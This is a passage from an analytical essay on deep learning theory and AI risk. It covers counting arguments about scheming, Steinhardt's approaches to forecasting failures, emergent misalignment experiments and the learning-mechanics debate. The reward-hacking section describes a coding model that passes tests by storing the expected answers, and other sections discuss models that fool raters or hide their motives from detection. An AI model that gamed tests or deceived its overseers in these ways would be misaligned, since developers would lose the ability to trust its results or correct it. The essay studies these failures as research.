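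A model may not even have a definite goal for training to select. Belrose and Pope regard goals as a way of summarising behaviour. They imagine a hospital's planning system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system generated enough plans, it might pick one that involves cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, because that plan happened to get the best rating. Although the system contains an explicit objective, it wouldn't look for clever ways of avoiding lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers.

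The example is a good warning against inferring a system's conduct from one of its parts. However, people sometimes represent a goal and plan around it, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. If an AI system planned like this, its goal would help explain its behaviour as well as summarise it. Before researchers could test a deduction about a particular model's goals, they would need a way to tell whether it plans like this or whether the goal only summarises its behaviour.

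### Thought experiments and trends

In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasts two ways of thinking about such risks, which he calls the Engineering and Philosophy approaches. Researchers taking the Engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those taking the Philosophy approach consider very advanced systems directly, often through thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones, such as Nick Bostrom's AI that turns everything into paperclips.

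The two approaches lead to different priorities. An engineer might try to fix a self-driving car that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Someone who takes the Philosophy approach might expect more data to solve that problem, and worry instead about tasks for which people can't provide correct examples even in principle.

Steinhardt at first mostly took the Engineering approach, but he came to think that most machine learning researchers greatly underrate the Philosophy approach. He argues for it using their own method, extrapolation from the history of AI. Larger systems have repeatedly shown qualitatively new behaviour, such as in-context learning, so researchers should expect some current trends to break. Some important failures may be absent from present systems and then appear too quickly for developers to wait and see. Steinhardt's *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022) argues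 that thought experiments can often reveal such risks.

He also thinks the Philosophy approach underrates experiments, because empirical findings generalise surprisingly far. One of his examples, discovered in 2013, is that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input can make a network give a wrong answer. As far as he knew in 2022, this was still true of every neural network, despite large changes in how developers trained them. Another is that training on more general data reduces the number of examples a network needs for a particular task, which also held for much more capable models.

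In biology, the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria, made discoveries that also held for much more complex organisms. A reader of Steinhardt's series objected that these biologists already knew a lot about humans. An alien who had seen only bacteria might conclude that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two. This is a fair objection to relying on experiments alone, since nobody has yet studied the AI systems the findings are supposed to apply to.

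Steinhardt's view of generalisation bears on the counting argument because he thinks a network that does well on varied training data will behave in new situations in one of a fairly small number of natural ways. A network that has seen only American street signs might ignore the words on a French sign or treat it as a similar American one, but it won't behave arbitrarily. If doing what people want is one of 1,000 natural ways to generalise, about ten yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick it out.

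Those answers are hard to get. If one alternative to the intended behaviour is fooling the people who rate the model's outputs, their ratings may not distinguish the two. Steinhardt hopes that better tools for examining networks internally could tell them apart. He accepts that measurements would be unreliable for a deceptive AI much smarter than humans, and says the aim should be to keep training from producing one.

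He advises using several sources of evidence and giving them different weights. In *Anchor weights for ML*, he gives current machine learning a weight of 4, other complex systems 3, thought experiments 2 and comparisons with humans 0.3. These numbers are his own judgements, and he says the right weights depend on the question. It seems sensible to give thought experiments less weight than measurements, but how much less should depend on how well each has predicted the behaviour of AI systems so far.

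### Reward hacking, a failure predicted by argument

One successful prediction is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. It can be expected because training strengthens behaviour that scores well. If a system finds a way to exploit a flaw in the scoring, and this scores higher than doing the task, training will strengthen the exploit.

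For example, suppose a coding model gets a point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Its genuine attempts to solve the problem pass 60% of the time, while programs that store the expected answers pass 95% of the time. Once the model occasionally writes programs that store the answers, training will make it write them more often.

People first made this argument in the abstract, and developers have since documented reward hacking in models as large as the ones they deploy. Steinhardt reports that his Engineering and Philosophy approaches agree on the broader problem of systems with the wrong objectives. The Engineering approach relies on examples such as Facebook's recommender system, while the Philosophy approach relies on conceptual arguments like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

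This deduction is more reliable than the counting argument because it requires far fewer assumptions. Its conclusion is only about which behaviour training will strengthen, not what the system wants. Anyone can measure the score, and researchers can check separately whether the scoring has a flaw and whether the model ever exploits it. Carlsmith reasons similarly when he predicts that careless human feedback will lead models to appear better-intentioned than they are, because that behaviour will earn good ratings.

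Even so, the argument doesn't establish how often reward hacking will happen. That depends partly on what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how far below the maximum score a model's behaviour can fall before training corrects it. With a lot of slack, an honest model may survive training even though a dishonest one could score higher. Carlsmith suspects that slack varies between stages of training, but he doesn't know how much there will be.

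### Emergent misalignment, a failure found by experiment

Researchers discovered another important failure, called emergent misalignment, by experiment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models also gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, including questions about power and society.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the work that followed. Betley and colleagues pointed out that, unlike "jailbroken" models, which have been tricked into ignoring their restrictions, the fine-tuned models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Other researchers got the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families.

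A very small change to a model can be enough to alter its conduct. One experiment used a single rank-1 adapter, which adds a correction to one of the model's matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The correction depends on one combination of the layer's inputs and shifts the outputs in one direction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

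In hindsight, we can argue for this result. The fine-tuning data fit both a tendency to cause harm in general and a tendency to do so only when writing code, and the general tendency may be simpler. But someone could have argued just as plausibly that fine-tuning on code would affect only code. To choose between these arguments in advance, a theorist would have needed to know which change was easier for that model to learn.

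In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations in the course of training, the original model and the data. They varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could fit the narrow data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who looked for narrower solutions by adding a penalty based on how much the model's output probabilities had changed.

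Zhang and colleagues had more success with the original model. They could predict how well aligned its answer to a test question would be after the narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity on that question beforehand. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions, with moderate to high overlap. This helps explain how training on one topic can affect answers about another.

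These findings might let a developer predict which questions will produce bad answers before fine-tuning a model, which the counting argument doesn't allow. But they are empirical regularities, and nobody has derived them from the update rule. They also don't show that the models were scheming, since a model that openly gives hostile answers isn't hiding its motives. They do show that good generalisation in the statistical sense needn't be good for people, because a model can learn a broad pattern from narrow data and apply it consistently even though its developers didn't want it to.

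### From possibilities to probabilities

Carlsmith agrees that whether models scheme is ultimately an empirical question. He defends theoretical arguments because developers may have to decide before they have good evidence. Researchers can train a model to have some of the ingredients of scheming, such as a harmful long-term goal, but this doesn't show how often those ingredients arise unintentionally. The best evidence would be catching a schemer that nobody created on purpose, but a schemer would try to avoid being caught.

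The arguments are useful for deciding what to test. Researchers can look for each of the three requirements for scheming separately, beginning with whether a model understands that it is in training. The counting argument gives developers a reason not to treat good behaviour in ordinary tests as proof of good motives. Carlsmith also uses the theory to suggest precautions, such as training on shorter tasks or testing models more aggressively before they understand their situation. Researchers can try these measures on existing models without first agreeing on how likely scheming is.

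The arguments can't supply a probability. The estimates of 25% and 0.1% differ by a factor of 250, and no measurement or theorem about training shows which is closer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* expresses distrust of confident predictions about the motives of future AI, whether optimistic or pessimistic. A commenter replied that people can't avoid probabilities, because the bets they would accept reveal what they think is likely. Developers make such a bet when they release a model, namely that it is safe enough. But a probability used for a decision is still a personal judgement, and calling it a deduction from the theory of training would make it look better supported than it is. Some precautions may be easy enough to be worth taking at either 0.1% or 25%, and developers can adopt those without settling the argument.

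## Is a general theory of deep learning on its way?

Both sides of the argument about scheming need to know which solutions training favours, and a general theory of deep learning might provide the answer. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors published their case for such a theory, which they call learning mechanics because training moves a network through the space of possible parameters much as forces move an object through physical space. They list ten questions that they expect the theory to resolve within the next decade, including whether networks minimise some precise measure of complexity among the functions that fit their data.

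### The evidence for learning mechanics

The case for a general theory rests on five kinds of progress. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and they can simplify others by letting the width or depth go to infinity. Experimenters have found simple laws, such as scaling laws and the plateau in sharpness. Researchers know how to adjust some hyperparameters when a network or a batch grows. Networks with different designs also often turn out alike.

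The work on hyperparameters includes a rule for batch size that takes only a few lines to derive. Take a stretch of training that uses E examples in batches of B, short enough that the average slope hardly changes. It has E/B steps, so the average slope moves a parameter by a total proportional to ηE/B, where η is the learning rate. Chance differences between batches also move the parameter. The error in one batch's gradient is proportional to 1/√B, and the errors partly cancel over E/B steps, so their total effect is proportional to

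η × (1/√B) × √(E/B) = η√E/B

Both totals depend on η and B only through the ratio η/B, so doubling η and B together should leave the run almost unchanged. Engineers already used this as a rule of thumb for ordinary gradient descent. Adam, however, divides each gradient by its typical size, which is proportional to 1/√B when chance differences dominate. Both totals then depend on η/√B, so a batch four times as large needs a learning rate only twice as high. Simon and colleagues credit the rule for Adam to a 2022 paper by Malladi and colleagues.

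Some of the evidence that different networks turn out alike comes from a 2024 experiment on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Two models with quite different architectures produced nearly identical images when they started from the same noise. Theorists have since made accurate predictions about such models by assuming they favour local patterns and adapt to geometric structures in images. Simon and colleagues call this a partial explanation.

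These successes are real but selected. In an interview for Imbue's *learning mechanics*, Kunin says that the list isn't comprehensive and covers the approaches the group found most promising. Simon, whose research is funded by Imbue, an AI company, recalls that it began as advice for young researchers. Several of the fourteen produced the results they cite, and a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. Simon and colleagues also concede that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning.

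They want the mature theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Being fundamental is probably the hardest requirement. Theorists may start with convenient assumptions, but they must eventually derive them from the basic description of training. The central flow doesn't yet meet this standard on its own, because it takes the plateau in sharpness from experiment. "Comprehensive" means covering the course of training, the internal representations and the final parameters together, though not in every detail. "Useful" includes reducing the need to tune hyperparameters, helping developers design datasets and giving AI safety work a rigorous foundation.

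A humble theory includes a description of where it stops working, which is also the second of the five tests for relying on a deduction. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. But their seven requirements don't include an estimate of the error in a particular prediction, which an engineer would need before deciding not to run a test.

In an essay on his website, Simon describes his method as figuring something out and then checking it. In the interview, he explains how this can work with large AI laboratories, whose teams measure how the best value of one hyperparameter changes with another. If they find that it grows roughly as the square of the other, a theorist can often work out why.

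### Finite networks as approximations to infinite ones

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, a belief Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, adding width or depth to a network makes the approximation more accurate, just as dividing a metal beam into a finer mesh gives engineers a more accurate calculation of how it bends. This would explain why larger networks work better.

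The training run with one parameter shows how such an approximation behaves. Suppose the curvature is 1 and the parameter starts at 1. With infinitely small steps, it would fall to 0.368 after one unit of training time (the learning rate times the number of steps). Ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1 take it to 0.349, and a hundred steps with a learning rate of 0.01 take it to 0.366, so steps ten times smaller make the error about ten times smaller. But the approximation can be useless when the steps are too large. Four steps with a learning rate of 2.5 take the parameter to 5.06, when infinitely small steps would have brought it almost to zero.

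Simon says in the interview that finite width just adds corrections proportional to 1/width. If so, theorists could estimate the error of an infinite-width prediction. Suppose a network reaches a loss of 2.60 at a width of 1,000 and 2.55 at a width of 2,000. The infinite-width loss would then be 2.50, and a network with a width of 10,000 should reach 2.51. Real language models may not follow this pattern. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, which reduces the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula by about 38%, whereas a 1/width correction would fall by 50%. The comparison is rough because the networks used to fit that formula also differed in depth.

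It also matters which quantities go to infinity, and in what order. For example, the interference between tokens that undermines μP's alignment assumption disappears if only the width goes to infinity, grows without bound if only the batch size does, and stays the same if both grow in proportion. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that many such limits give different results when taken in a different order, and say that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely.

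They say the hypothesis would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nobody could get in any other way. One candidate is the learning rate, since Damian and colleagues found that networks in one standard setting generalised better when the steps were large. However, the central flow reproduces the effect of large steps on training by adding a penalty for high curvature to a smooth path. A supporter could say that large steps only save compute in getting a benefit that is also available without them. This defence is reasonable, but it shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, because a critic would have to rule out every other way of getting the same benefit.

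### From alchemy to engineering

In 2017 the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi told a conference that his field had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, replied that engineering often precedes theory. Simon and colleagues agree with LeCun about the history, noting that people built steam engines before they had thermodynamics. But they also agree with Rahimi, writing that training and applying large models "remains more alchemy than science".

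LeCun's point explains why engineers can work without a theory, but it doesn't show that a theory will arrive in time to be useful. Carnot published his theory 112 years after Newcomen's engine started pumping. Until then, people could rely on an engine only because they had watched it, or one like it, run.

Deep learning theory and research methods have both changed since Rahimi's talk in 2017. Nguyen names scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks as two parts of deep learning theory that let researchers predict well beyond what they have measured. The neural tangent kernel, μP and the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues all appeared after the talk. In 2019, the position paper *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* listed hypothesis testing and uncertainty estimation among the field's missing pieces. By 2026, a conference workshop was devoted to controlled experiments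 that could support or refute existing theories.

The organisers of that workshop, ICLR's *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)*, say that rigorous theorems have so far covered only overly simplified settings. Their remedy resembles the one that *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* had drawn from how physicists work.

Even so, Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that most successes still come from exploration, not from confirming a prediction. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes clear concepts and scientific understanding from what he calls operational rigor, making systems work reliably through testing, monitoring and careful design. Aircraft engineers base such work on well-understood theory, but he argues that in AI it takes the place of theory. The success of scaling has also made explanations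 less urgent, because developers can often improve a system with more data and computation without knowing why it works.

Operational rigor works well as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. A test with only cows in fields would not have revealed the problem. No existing theory reliably identifies which new inputs are too different from the training data.

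### How much would the theory cover?

In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan is more persuaded that there will be some theory of deep learning than that it will be broad or useful. Even if learning mechanics succeeds, he expects it to cover only some aspects of deep learning. He sees no hope of using it to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, let alone to audit that network rigorously.

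Simon and colleagues mostly leave that task to mechanistic interpretability, but they think their theory could be used to test the assumptions behind it. One assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal values. If an auditor searches a model for a direction that represents deception and finds none, the result is reassuring only if the model couldn't represent deception in some other way. Nobody yet has a theory that establishes when a language model's features must be directions. Such a theory would make the audit more informative, but it wouldn't replace the audit.

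A related objection is that a model's behaviour is too far removed from the equations of training. Simon answers in the interview that it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. Learning mechanics would likewise support the study of a model's behaviour, not replace it, and interpretability would connect the two.

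This answer depends on the levels separating as neatly as they do in the natural sciences, and Nguyen gives some reason to doubt that they do. He says it is often unclear whether a behaviour in deep learning comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the course of training, the data or a combination of these. He thinks this is one reason people call deep learning alchemy but don't say the same of medicine, which also lacks a complete theory. Emergent misalignment fits his description, since researchers have looked for its causes in several of these places.

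The computer scientist Boaz Barak goes further and suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists. Simon and colleagues don't promise a theory that describes everything, which they compare to a map as large as the world. For large language models, they hope for "local theories" of separate parts of the process in the near term. Besides μP, their examples include new optimisers and a method, based on the neural tangent kernel, for tracing a model's outputs to its training examples.

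Simon hopes that these local theories will grow and connect within about a decade. Decades of earlier failure are some evidence against this, but he and his colleagues reply that successful deep learning is recent, experiments are now quick, and many more people are working on the problem. Local theories would be useful even if Barak is right, but without links between them, nobody could deduce from the update rule how a model will act.

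### Data and artificial theorists

Other critics say the field lacks a theory of data. One commenter on Chan's review observed that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. But it isn't clear how we would work that out if we had only a function that calculated the loss for each task. A theory would need to identify similar tasks to predict which skills will carry over from one to another.

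Chan replied that the learner matters too, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. He also asked why we should expect an adequate explanation to exist at all, whether in the data or in the learning process. Simon and colleagues agree that we need theories of both. They hope that a small set of statistics contains most of what a network learns from, and point to patterns that many datasets share, such as the power law that word frequencies follow, known as Zipf's law.

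The last objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that experts will probably work alongside AI systems for some time, and that overseeing AI will require a theory people can understand. Chan finds this their weakest reply, largely because he disagrees that present work is useful. The prediction about experts is a forecast of AI progress, and nothing in the theory of training supports it. But the objection is about who will develop the theory, not whether one is possible. If an AI system derived the exponent of a scaling law, people could still test it by training networks.

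### Disagreements about facts and about the word "theory"

Chan and the proponents of learning mechanics disagree less than they seem to, because part of their dispute is about what counts as a theory. Both expect learning mechanics to describe averages and other summary quantities, and neither expects it to reveal a particular network's algorithm. Chan thinks this is too little for a scientific theory of deep learning. But thermodynamics is a theory of heat engines, even though a mechanic can't use it to find a leaking valve.

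How people define "theory" also affects their claims about its usefulness. In the interview, Simon counts the scaling relationships that laboratories measure as an early form of theory. By that standard, developers use theory whenever they plan a large training run. Chan's doubts were about academic theories of learning, so both accounts could be true. Laboratories could determine from their own records how often developers use a derived rule and how much compute it saves them.

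Experiments can also test whether a few statistics of the data are enough. Cagnetta and colleagues needed only two exponents, measured from the text, to predict how fast the loss falls as the amount of training text grows. Researchers could measure the same exponents for other kinds of text and publish their predictions before training the networks. The choice between calling the result a theory of data and a theory of learning is mostly a matter of labelling.

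The Discretization Hypothesis will become a clearer factual question once someone specifies the infinite network and how quickly finite networks should approach it. Barak's suspicion is harder to test. Theorists could refute it by producing a full theory, if everyone agreed beforehand on what "full" meant, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it.
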